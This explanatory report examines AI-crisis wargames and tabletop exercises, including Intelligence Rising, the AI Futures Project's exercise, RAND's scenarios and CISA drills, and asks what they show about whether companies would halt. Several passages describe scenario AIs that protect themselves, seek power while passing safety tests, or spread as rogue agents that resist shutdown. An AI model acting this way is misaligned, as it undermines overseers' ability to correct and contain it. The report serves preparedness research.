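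DISA's method of attacking its own networks could have provided stronger evidence. DISA could have run the same unannounced test at 40 bases, put a randomly chosen half of them through an exercise, and repeated the test at all 40 a few months later with new attacks of similar difficulty. If the bases that did the exercise improved more than the others, the exercise would be a likely reason. Neither satisfaction surveys nor a simple before-and-after comparison of performance can separate the effect of an exercise from that of new software, extra staff or a frightening news story.

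Recurring exercises can show whether a problem keeps coming back, but progress is hard to measure because the scenario and participants change. In Cyber Storm, which the US government has run since 2006, public agencies and private companies practise responding together to a large cyber attack. A problem found in one edition of such an exercise may return in a later one because new companies have joined, or disappear because the new scenario didn't test it. Organisers could avoid this by repeating one small part unchanged each time, such as a test of how long a company takes to warn the others about an intrusion.

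Problems of authority seem especially likely to recur, because staff move on and new agencies appear. Twenty-five years after Solar Sunrise, Vatis said the need for a body with the power to coordinate everyone else "seems to have to be relearned continually".

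## Games in which players run competing AI companies

Two games explore how competing AI companies, with no shared boss to settle their disputes, might act when each fears that another will get ahead. Intelligence Rising follows companies and governments through a decade or more of AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, runs an exercise that begins in 2027, just after one company has made a breakthrough. Both games are wargames, because each player's decisions affect the others, though the organisers call them tabletop exercises.

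### A turn of Intelligence Rising

Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), conceived the game after joining a three-person role-play in 2017 about the future of AI. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. In the earliest versions of the game, players could do whatever they liked, and an expert facilitator decided what happened next. Avin and his colleagues wrote fixed rules in 2019 and later added formal winning conditions while adapting the game for online play.

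The game usually has four teams, most often of two or three people each. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies such as Tencent and Google's owner, Alphabet. A turn lasts about half an hour and represents two years. Most games run for four to six turns.

In each turn, a team takes two policy actions, one of which can be secret, and assigns its AI researchers to projects. The actions can be almost anything, such as recruiting scientists, lobbying for a law, hacking a rival or blockading Taiwan. Teams can negotiate before choosing, and they often lie. Each team commits to its choices without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then resolves them all at once.

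The facilitator decides the outcomes of actions using scores for each team's military strength, influence, cyber capability and budget. He rolls several six-sided dice for an action, counts each five or six as a success, and then tells the players what happened.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart in which each discovery makes others possible. One branch covers language and knowledge of the world, and another covers systems that learn by trial and reward. A discovery may attract more researchers to the company, and a product may bring in money. The tree also includes safety research, which uses researchers who could otherwise work on the next breakthrough. New technology can also cause problems such as disinformation. A score for global stability starts at seven out of ten and falls if nobody deals with these problems.

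At the fourth and highest level, a team can build either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means a system that pursues goals, or an equally transformative broad set of AI services. The facilitator then makes a final roll to decide whether the system is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds. If several teams deploy such systems, the facilitator rolls for each one, and a single failure leads to a bad ending for everyone. For example, if two systems each have a 70% chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is 49%.

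### What the facilitators saw

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Three of the four authors, Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and James Fox, ran the games. The fourth, Alexander Saeri, had each of them list recurring patterns separately, then led a session in which they grouped their answers.

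When teams did all their research openly, the companies almost always began to race. They poached one another's researchers and chose projects that would speed up later work. Company players spent a lot of time telling governments, including the rival country's, that AI safety mattered, but often gave it low priority inside the company. Companies close to the most advanced AI tended either to ignore safety until the very end or to press governments to pay for it, and then hurried to fill the gaps before deployment.

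Reportedly, no team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Still, almost every game had at least one team that championed safety, although the facilitators suspected that some did so to gain influence. Some groups also agreed to pause before anyone reached the most advanced systems, and this often prevented a catastrophe.

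Agreements to slow down were rare and fragile. When one existed, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with many researchers chose to cheat.

Players who wrote about one online game describe how an agreement to stop most work on more capable AI broke down. The American team had spent six years of game time persuading China and both companies to accept it. Meanwhile, China built a lead in cyber power that threatened to win it the game. The Americans agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into cyber weapons, but Alphabet began working openly towards AGI instead. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons.

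The player running Alphabet did not intend to be reckless. He reasoned that somebody would build the technology, and that it should be the company with the most researchers and safety work. A real executive could easily make the same argument, and people inside the company would find it hard to refute.

### How much of the race comes from the rules

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) said the project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. The game can validate that alarm only if players had a reasonable chance of behaving differently.

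*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of slides for new players, lists two ways to win. A team can win by safely developing AGI or the alternative set of services, or by holding a three-point lead in one of the four resources for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if anyone develops the most advanced AI without sufficient safety measures. The slides list no way for all teams to win together, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game is implicitly zero-sum.

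Suppose a company's new system has a 50% chance of being safe, and one more turn of safety research would raise this to 90%. If the company waits, there is a 50% chance that its rival will deploy first, with a system that is also 50% likely to be safe. A win counts as 1 and a catastrophe as 0.

- Deploying now is worth 0.5.
- Waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if the company gets no value from a rival's safe success.
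- Waiting is worth 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 if the company values a rival's safe success as much as its own.

Given the same risks, a player who cares only about winning should therefore deploy at once, while a player who mainly wants the world to survive should wait. One of the American players in the online game concluded afterwards that another team's victory would have been better than everyone losing. He had noticed something similar during play but set it aside because he thought he was supposed to be competing. He wanted a version that everyone could win together.

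This objection can be overstated, because the rules did not force players to race. An unsafe system makes everyone lose, so a team that neglects safety reduces its own chance of winning. Players could also write treaties, and some groups paused. The early free-form games had no formal winning conditions and could have provided a useful comparison, but the study covers only later games.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues also designed the game so that "companies will race ahead" unless governments act early, as they explain in the *Futures* version of *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025). They made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would consider that possibility. The finding that companies outpace governments therefore partly reflects the game's design.

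Some of the facilitators' rulings had a similar effect. For example, when the American government tried to nationalise a company, facilitators could require extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The study lists the difficulty of nationalising American companies among its recurring patterns. That difficulty may well be realistic, but the facilitators introduced it through their rulings. In the online game, the facilitator also made a halt look much less worthwhile by explaining that companies nobody was playing would continue their research even if every team stopped.

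The end of the session may have mattered even more. Often, several teams reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. A company that delayed then would have had no later turn to benefit from its caution, and after four hours of play many people would have wanted to see the dice rolled. Unlike SIGNAL's researchers, Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report whether their results hold without the final turn, so it is unclear how much their finding about deployment is due to competition and how much to the game being about to end.

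In the online game, the Chinese team gained a decisive cyber advantage and then chose to spend years checking its system before full deployment. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no team delayed, unless that claim covers only delays in response to a specific warning, or the game was not one of the 43. The decision is consistent with the idea that pressure from rivals discourages caution, because by then China had no serious rival left. But this is only one case, and China had also just won a war, which may have influenced the decision.

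### Who was playing the companies

Groups from AI companies took part in four of the 43 games, in May 2021, September 2021, April 2022 and May 2023. The first three took place when companies were under much less pressure to release general-purpose chatbots, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The study doesn't report the four games separately or describe the participants' jobs, and engineers might have played very differently from executives.

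Students and trainees were much more common. University courses, student groups and non-academic training courses accounted for 19 games. Five more took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often very concerned about AI risk. Overall, at least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so.

It is unclear how this affected the results. People who worry about AI risk might play more cautiously than a real company would, in which case their failure to delay deployment is strong evidence that competition is hard to resist. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out this contrast. But players who already think AI companies are reckless may play them that way, because the instructions ask players to act as their characters would. The game would then collect the players' opinions about AI companies, which are stated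 estimates.

The facilitators have some evidence that roles are difficult to play well. Even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Most players were from Europe and the United States, and many felt more comfortable playing Western organisations than Chinese ones, but the authors doubt that feeling comfortable made their portrayals accurate.

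Green's students did well without having held the roles they played, but he could check their decisions against known outcomes. Nobody yet knows how a race to AGI will end, so nobody can score Intelligence Rising the same way.

CSER surveys participants before and after they play. It could usefully ask them beforehand what they expect an AI company to do when a safety problem threatens to delay a launch. If players who expected recklessness then acted more recklessly than the others, the results would reflect players' beliefs about companies as well as the pressure of the game.

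Games with more current AI company staff would also help, and the contacts needed to arrange them seem to exist. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that oversees Intelligence Rising, was due to present another game in June 2026 with experts from Google DeepMind and a British government research agency, according to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026). That game, Science 2030, is about the use of AI in science.

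### Relying on the facilitators' memories

The facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking eleven themes by how strongly they had featured. They completed 17 forms for the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games, but many games probably have no detailed record.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that things happened "often" or "generally" without giving counts. A facilitator is likely to remember a game that ended in nuclear war better than one in which two companies funded a safety project. The claim that no team delayed deployment is easier to trust in one respect, because a delay at the climax of a game would be memorable, but confirming it would require records of every ending.

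Online games were harder to follow. Gruetzemacher told Axios that online players "tend to lose interest or work on emails or something". The facilitators also had to keep track of several video chats and private messages at once. They could miss a company team's discussion of whether to take safety seriously, but they would have seen how the team assigned its researchers because they had to resolve those choices.

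The authors acknowledge most of these limitations. They write that the facilitators, who also helped design the game, pushed its stories in particular directions "both explicitly and implicitly". The facilitators had exchanged lessons throughout the four years, so their three sets of recollections were not independent. They also came from similar backgrounds and tended to recruit new facilitators through their own networks. The authors would like other teams to design and run their own games so that researchers can compare the results.

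The facilitators describe the pauses that prevented catastrophes as "perhaps less realistic", which suggests how their expectations could have influenced what they saw. They may be right, but whether a company would pause is what an outsider wants to know. Someone judging the game who thinks a pause is unrealistic may make it harder to achieve or give it less attention afterwards.

A study using Intelligence Rising could easily have different people run the game and judge the results, as Halden did with its simulator. Someone who had not designed the game could watch recordings, count the researchers each company assigned to safety in each turn, and compare that number with what the company had told governments.

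The game's purpose helps explain the weak records. CSER's first listed aim is for the most transformative AI and its risks to "feel more plausible", especially to students and to policy staff in government and companies. A facilitator who wants to convey the dangers of a race has good reason to let one develop, even if that weakens the research.

### What the game still tells an outsider

The game supports the claim that when the first company to reach advanced AI wins and safety work uses up scarce researchers, even people who know about AI risk often leave safety until late. This suggests that hiring people who care about safety may not be enough if the company's incentives discourage safety work.

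Real companies may not face such a stark contest. A company that comes second can still sell its products, and one that deploys a dangerous system may face lawsuits or lose staff. Players often rejected the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators suspect this was partly a lack of imagination, but many players may also have doubted that the stakes were so extreme.

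The most useful detail may be that companies tried to get governments to pay for safety. The winning conditions gave them a reason to avoid the cost, but no rule required them to lobby, and different groups kept doing it. An outsider could look for similar behaviour in a real company by comparing what it asks governments to do about safety with the staff and computing power it gives its own safety teams.

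The game provides very little evidence about the first response to an incident. Each turn covers two years, so a two-week pause like OpenAI's in August 2026 would be too short to show up in the game. A company team never has to decide whether to wake the chief executive or stop a training run before the facts are clear. An exercise meant to study those decisions needs a much shorter timescale.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

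Daniel Kokotajlo, the executive director of the AI Futures Project, used to work on governance research at OpenAI. The project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they surpass humans by the end of 2027. According to the project's *About Us* page, more than a dozen exercises, with hundreds of participants, informed the scenario. The project has since run the exercise more than 30 times in total.

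The exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. It starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human. China has stolen the system and is running its own copy. The project chose this date because it considers its predictions after that point much less reliable.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing a crisis simulation with about a dozen people. One played the US president, another played his chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable at the pace set out in *AI 2027*. A facilitator from that project guided the game.

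Adler began by rolling dice to determine what his AI character valued. The possible results include an AI that shares human values, one that doesn't, and mixtures of the two. His AI wasn't evil, but it would protect itself if that conflicted with doing what was right for humanity. He admits that his plans were probably worse than any a superintelligent AI would devise.

The two games treat safety differently.

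| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered by a round | Two years | A few months |
| How dice affect safety | A roll at deployment decides whether the system is safe | A roll at the start gives the AI its goals |
| Who controls the AI | No separate player | A player pursuing those goals |
| Formal way to win | Yes | None described; players pursue their characters' goals |
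| Number of runs | 43 in the study | More than 30 |

Having a person play the AI makes the exercise more relevant to incidents, because a company may have to decide whether to trust a system whose goals it can't see. In one run, American companies tested an AI that wanted power but also had ethical limits. The tests missed its desire for power because they looked mainly for extreme misbehaviour, which that AI would not have shown. A written plan to halt when a test finds something wrong would not have helped. The exercise exposed this weakness without anyone having to predict how likely it is in reality.

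The exercise is less suited to showing whether companies would choose to race. Players don't have to score points, which removes one of the problems with Intelligence Rising, but the race has already begun when play starts. AI also keeps improving on schedule unless someone intervenes, so it is unsurprising that most runs end with superintelligence. Similar events in the exercise would not be strong evidence for *AI 2027* either, because the exercises helped shape the scenario and the scenario now supplies their starting point.

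The participants have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. The company researchers are a promising choice because they should know something about how their employers make decisions. But the project doesn't say which roles they played. A Google DeepMind researcher who plays the president has no experience of the job, and even one who plays a chief executive has to guess how a boss he may rarely meet would act.

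### Two runs with different governments

One participant has compared two runs in which different governments took the danger seriously. In the first, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in the second run, where the Chinese government was the worried and competent one and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable.

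The participant said this was because China had much less bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence over other countries, and it could hope to win the race if talks failed. The Chinese government would gladly have accepted an American offer to pause, but the United States didn't want a pause and China had little to offer in exchange for one. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have played more aggressively, though it had only about nine months before superintelligence arrived.

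This explanation is plausible, but two runs are too few to confirm it. The AI's goals can differ between runs, and a more cooperative AI could have made the pause much easier. Different players might also have negotiated better. To separate these causes, the organisers would have to keep the AI's goals the same and repeat each version with several groups.

The comparison also concerns governments. The companies were supposed to act roughly as people expect them to, so it can't test whether those expectations are right. It does suggest that an outsider should not study a developer in isolation, because whether a company stops may depend less on its own plan than on whether the leading country's government makes the company's rivals stop too.

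Intelligence Rising produced similar results. Its facilitators found that cooperation usually required a government to step in, for example by taking over a company or forming a partnership with it. The agreement between the two games is only modest evidence, because their designers and many of their players have similar concerns about AI. Still, neither game gives much reason to expect companies to organise a lasting halt by themselves.

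### Results that could be counted

The AI Futures Project describes its results only in general terms. Cyberattacks happen in every run of the game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs escalate to a world war. Sometimes governments fail to act and the leading company gains power over them. A total count of outcomes is hard to find for 2025 or 2026, so outsiders can't tell how often a company halted its research or what persuaded it to.

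Dice assign the AI's goals at random, so if the project published the goals and outcome of every run, researchers could check whether companies became more cautious when the AI was in fact dangerous. They would need to separate the standard exercise from special versions, such as those with an unusually worried government.

Thirty runs would reveal only large differences. Suppose 15 had a dangerous AI, 15 had a safe one, and companies halted in about half of all runs. The standard error of the difference in halt rates would be √(0.25/15 + 0.25/15), or about 18 percentage points, so the difference would have to reach roughly 36 points to be statistically significant. Even without a significant result, a record of who ordered each halt and what the rival was doing at the time would be useful. The project could start keeping this record at its next exercise with one extra note-taker.

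## Government exercises on AI crises

In both games about AI races, whether companies stopped depended heavily on what governments did. Other exercises focus on how officials would handle an AI crisis, including what they would want from the companies. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a long series in which players advise an imaginary president. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ran an exercise in 2024 that brought together real AI companies and agencies.

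### How RAND's exercises work

The exercises in RAND's "Day After AGI" series usually simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. Between 10 and 16 people take part for two hours, and they don't need to prepare. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they debate options from their imaginary staff before recommending what the president should do. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again.

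These are tabletop exercises, because nobody plays the other side. RAND writes both turns in advance, so a group that recommends threatening China in the first turn apparently doesn't have to deal with China's reaction in the second.

The method is much older than the current interest in AGI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a "Day After" exercise, run six times in 1995, about a conflict with Iran that included attacks on information systems. By October 2025 RAND had run nine AGI scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Rich Girven, who writes about the series for RAND. He describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness". Notetakers therefore record which questions the players needed to answer, which capabilities they lacked, and which plans, or "playbooks", they wished someone had written.

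### Robot Insurgency

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

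*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario with very different groups, held over two months from spring 2025.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
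| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had government experience, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. Even so, all four groups debated who was behind the attack, doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines, and wanted China's help once they knew that AI agents were responsible. This is mild evidence that analysts can stand in for officials in exercises meant to identify likely problems. It is weaker evidence that analysts and officials would make the same choices, because the report doesn't break down recommendations by run.

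RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. Smith and colleagues don't list these changes, so if the groups' recommendations had differed, it would have been hard to tell whether the players or the revisions caused the difference. Many of the officials had worked on AI policy or shown an interest in it, and they may have accepted the idea of a rogue AI more readily than a typical cabinet would.

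### How blame shaped the response

In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

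Players thought these responses were mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking China to help contain an AI. If players thought China was 60% likely to be responsible and acted on that belief, they would run a 40% risk of having threatened a country that was not responsible and whose help they might need.

Waiting for better evidence would reduce this risk, but the players also feared further attacks. They said that not knowing what was coming would push them to act more aggressively.

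The groups looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots.

Attribution was important partly because of how RAND designed the exercise. RAND withheld the attacker's identity and made responding to that uncertainty a first-turn decision, so players were bound to discuss it. The conflict between the responses is more informative, although the staff options may have suggested some of it. The Solar Sunrise intrusions of 1998 offer some real-world support, since officials suspected Iraq and the intruders turned out to be teenagers.

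An AI developer could face a smaller version of this problem. If security staff suspect an outside hacker, they may leave a compromised system running to see what the intruder does. If the intruder is the company's own model, the delay could give it time to spread.

### What the players found missing

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do so. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, or how to switch off some without switching off all of them. Manufacturers would have to cooperate, and some would be in other countries. Players also wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that a rogue AI might already have compromised the communications needed to organise a response.

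To deal with the AI itself, players wanted to be able to analyse a model quickly, trace its origin or owner, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis. Every group looked for ways to counterattack, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since civilians might also destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

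RAND's list of capabilities is more useful for deciding what to investigate than what to buy, because participants could easily ask for capabilities in a two-hour meeting where they didn't have to pay for them. Notetakers also recorded capabilities that the discussion only implied, so some items on the list are partly the analysts' interpretation.

RAND is considering future runs in which players can attribute the attack quickly. This could be a useful experiment if RAND gave that ability to a random half of the groups. Faster attribution might lead to better decisions, or it might just make players more confident in decisions they would have made anyway.

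In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, and they wanted plans for continuing to develop it during a crisis. Officials might therefore ask a company to speed up when it wanted to stop work after an incident. A frightened government could have an effect similar to that of rival companies, which are the focus of most discussions of competitive pressure.

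### What recurred in other scenarios

Attribution was also a problem in Cyber Surprise, which RAND ran six times in 2025. In the scenario, described in the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, players learn that China has an AI system that is rapidly fixing the software weaknesses American spies rely on. Cyberattacks then hit the US economy and Taiwan. The attacker could be China, an AI outside its operators' control, or someone else exploiting the confusion. Players never settled who was responsible, but many still favoured aggressive measures, such as sabotaging the Chinese system, because they feared losing their chance to act.

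RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026 by former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China exploits Americans' anger about job losses and AI safety, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage quickly enough to respond. They also concluded that China's messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, though they were guessing how the public would react.

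Based on these games, RAND recommended that the government learn more about what developers are building and form partnerships with them before a crisis. It also recommended that AI companies make credible safety commitments. If the players were right about distrust, a company that broke a promise to halt after an incident could damage more than its own reputation.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The 119 participants' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought it better to restrict AI models or to pursue the people who might misuse them.

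Agreement between RAND's reports is weaker evidence than readers might assume from the number of runs. RAND designs the scenarios, and its notetakers look for missing capabilities and playbooks, so each report is likely to include some. The reports can also draw on the same games. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games, including runs of Cyber Surprise and of a scenario called Business and Civil Society. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also covers 26 games and includes Business and Civil Society, so adding the totals would probably count some games twice.

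Exercises run by other organisers give a little support to the finding that governments lack plans. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), a participant said after an April 2025 exercise in Washington that there was "no plan, no manual" for such crises. That spring, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start addressing the hardest scenarios immediately.

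### Companies as helpers

No AI company staff appear among the players in the Robot Insurgency runs. Players noted that most AI talent works in the private sector and suggested that the government might need a way to call on AI labs quickly. They treated the labs as a source of expertise, much as they might treat a national laboratory.

But the players also wanted to trace the AI agents to their owner. If the owner were an American developer, the company helping with the investigation could also be responsible for the attack. It would then have a good reason to work slowly or to emphasise evidence pointing to a foreign hacker. Nobody played the company, so the players never had to decide whether to believe it.

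The planned shutdowns raise a similar problem, because the exercise included no company that could refuse to carry them out. In a real crisis, a driverless taxi company might refuse to disable its fleet without a legal order or compensation, especially if a rival kept its own taxis running.

A developer has a larger part in Two Moonshots, a scenario in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players in the six runs saw that they needed to judge whether the company's technical claims were true. They often supported investment and looser energy regulation, and suggested giving AI labs access to sensitive or even classified data. A real company that expected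 such help would be tempted to exaggerate. However, the company's request in the exercise is scripted, so the exercise can show what officials might offer but not what a company would do to get it.

In RAND's economic games, players repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could resist oversight and gain control of political processes. RAND recommends that the government do its own evaluations of advanced AI instead of relying on developers' reports. In the Business and Civil Society scenario, players took the roles of business leaders, according to a description of the RAND report posted on Society Speaks' *الإمكانيات اللامحدودة* (2026). But a business leader responding to AI's effects on the economy faces a different decision from a developer whose own model has caused an incident.

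The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise began with a possible loss of control at an AI lab. The roles mentioned are government departments and foreign powers such as China, but not the lab, whose staff would know the most about such an incident.

Organisers could add a company without making the exercise much larger. An experienced executive could sit in another room with a private briefing on what had gone wrong and what the company stood to lose. The officials would have to phone the executive for information, and an observer could compare the answers with the briefing.

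Software might eventually play some of these parts. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of two congressional committees played the US government against an AI agent representing China. CSIS trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. There is no comparable record of how AI companies behave in a crisis, so an agent playing a company would depend much more on its designers' assumptions.

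### CISA's exercises with AI companies

In June 2024 CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 people spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a cyber incident that involved an AI system. CISA lists the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense among the participants, along with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Palantir and several security companies. Anthropic and Google are not named, but the list also includes other technology firms without naming them.

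The exercise tested how companies would respond to a multi-stage incident, and how they and the government would share information. A CISA official said in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* that it helped CISA and the companies work out whom to contact at each other's organisations. This result is modest but probably carries over well to a real crisis, because knowing whom to call helps however much pressure people are under.

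CISA used the exercises to develop an AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook, a guide to how companies and governments should work together. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA aimed to publish the playbook by the end of 2024, and federal guidance on AI incidents followed in 2026. By testing a draft so soon, CISA clearly improved on the British Treasury's slow follow-up to its 2004 exercise.

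Outsiders can learn much less about how the companies behaved. CISA did not disclose the simulated incident at the time, which Axios describes as standard practice. It later made the scenarios available, but a public after-action report on either exercise is hard to find. No public record shows whether a company hesitated to share information or waited for its lawyers. The press release issued the day after the first exercise includes praise from ten companies, but none had yet had time to act on what they learned.

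Some secrecy is defensible, because companies might refuse to take part if their mistakes became public. CISA could still have published anonymous results, such as how many companies would have reported the incident within an hour.

The type of incident may also have made cooperation easier. A company under attack usually has good reason to want the government's help. If its own model had caused the harm, it would have to consider lawsuits, worried customers and the competitors in the room. The scenarios are available, so researchers could rewrite one to put a company's own model at fault. Before any discussion, each company would privately write down what it would tell CISA and what it would tell its rivals.

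## Exercises inside AI companies and the rules that ask for them

AI developers also run their own exercises without government officials. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI promised safety drills for fast-moving emergencies, which would also test how well the company withstood pressures from its business and culture. Such a drill would come unusually close to showing what outsiders want to know, because it would have to include what the company would lose by stopping.

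The 2025 version of the framework doesn't appear to repeat the promise. OpenAI may still hold the drills, but published results are hard to find, so an outsider can't tell whether any took place or whether anyone in them hesitated over the cost of a halt.

Anthropic made a similar promise in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, saying it would run exercises to check that it was ready for incidents. Its examples included pausing training after a model reached a capability threshold and responding to a security breach involving a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A breach is much easier to rehearse realistically than a pause. Security staff can actually trace an intruder and cancel passwords during an exercise, whereas everyone rehearsing a pause knows that training will soon continue. A company could keep a general promise to run exercises without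 ever rehearsing a pause, even though that is the decision that would cost it the most.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge an exercise if they don't know what was supposed to happen. Guidelight AI Standards, which focuses on safety practices at frontier developers, found that few of the top AI companies had published plans for shutting down a model that resists human control, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*. Some may have unpublished plans. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that developers first set out how staff should escalate a problem, then hold regular exercises to check that the process works.

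### Rehearsing the political aftermath

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by Axios on 9 October, Curi (2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately gaming out a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely cause was a large cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Ya Libnan's repost of the article, *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), includes a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that in the company's exercises "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that OpenAI doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

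OpenAI's statement describes a tabletop exercise but doesn't specify how often the company rehearses, who takes part, or whether anyone has to order a halt.

The planning Curi describes includes looking for worst cases, but it is mainly about educating members of Congress. The executives see no chance of regulation passing now and want to influence the laws that would follow a first catastrophe. They assume the Democrats will be stronger after the midterm elections and will try to shut down AI quickly but find it difficult.

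This is very different from rehearsing containment, where engineers and managers must notice that a model has escaped, stop it and find out what it has reached. A company could plan its first call to Congress very well and still fail to stop the model. Retellings have already begun to blur this distinction, as they did with the Northern Rock exercise. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* refers to companies "running scenarios of a runaway AI wreaking havoc", and a reader could easily conclude that they were practising how to stop one.

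Preparing for the public's reaction is still worthwhile. British officials in 2007 had not planned how to announce a guarantee for depositors, and customers queued for days before the guarantee came. A developer whose model had disrupted payments would need to tell people quickly which services were safe to use. However, the reported planning is aimed more at legislators than at people whose payments fail.

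The political rehearsals could also contain useful evidence about whether companies would halt training. If executives expect Congress to respond to a catastrophe by shutting down AI, they might stop training voluntarily, hoping to avoid a harsher law. An exercise that included a rival but no politicians could then make a company look less willing to halt than it is. An outsider would learn a lot from knowing whether anyone in these sessions had proposed a halt, and what the others said.

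Many unnamed industry insiders also told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. This estimate may explain why companies are preparing, but it isn't a result of their exercises.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

A week after the Axios report, three US agencies recommended that developers rehearse containment. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST (the government's standards institute), NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, not AI that surpasses humans, because an executive order told agencies to replace the usual term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

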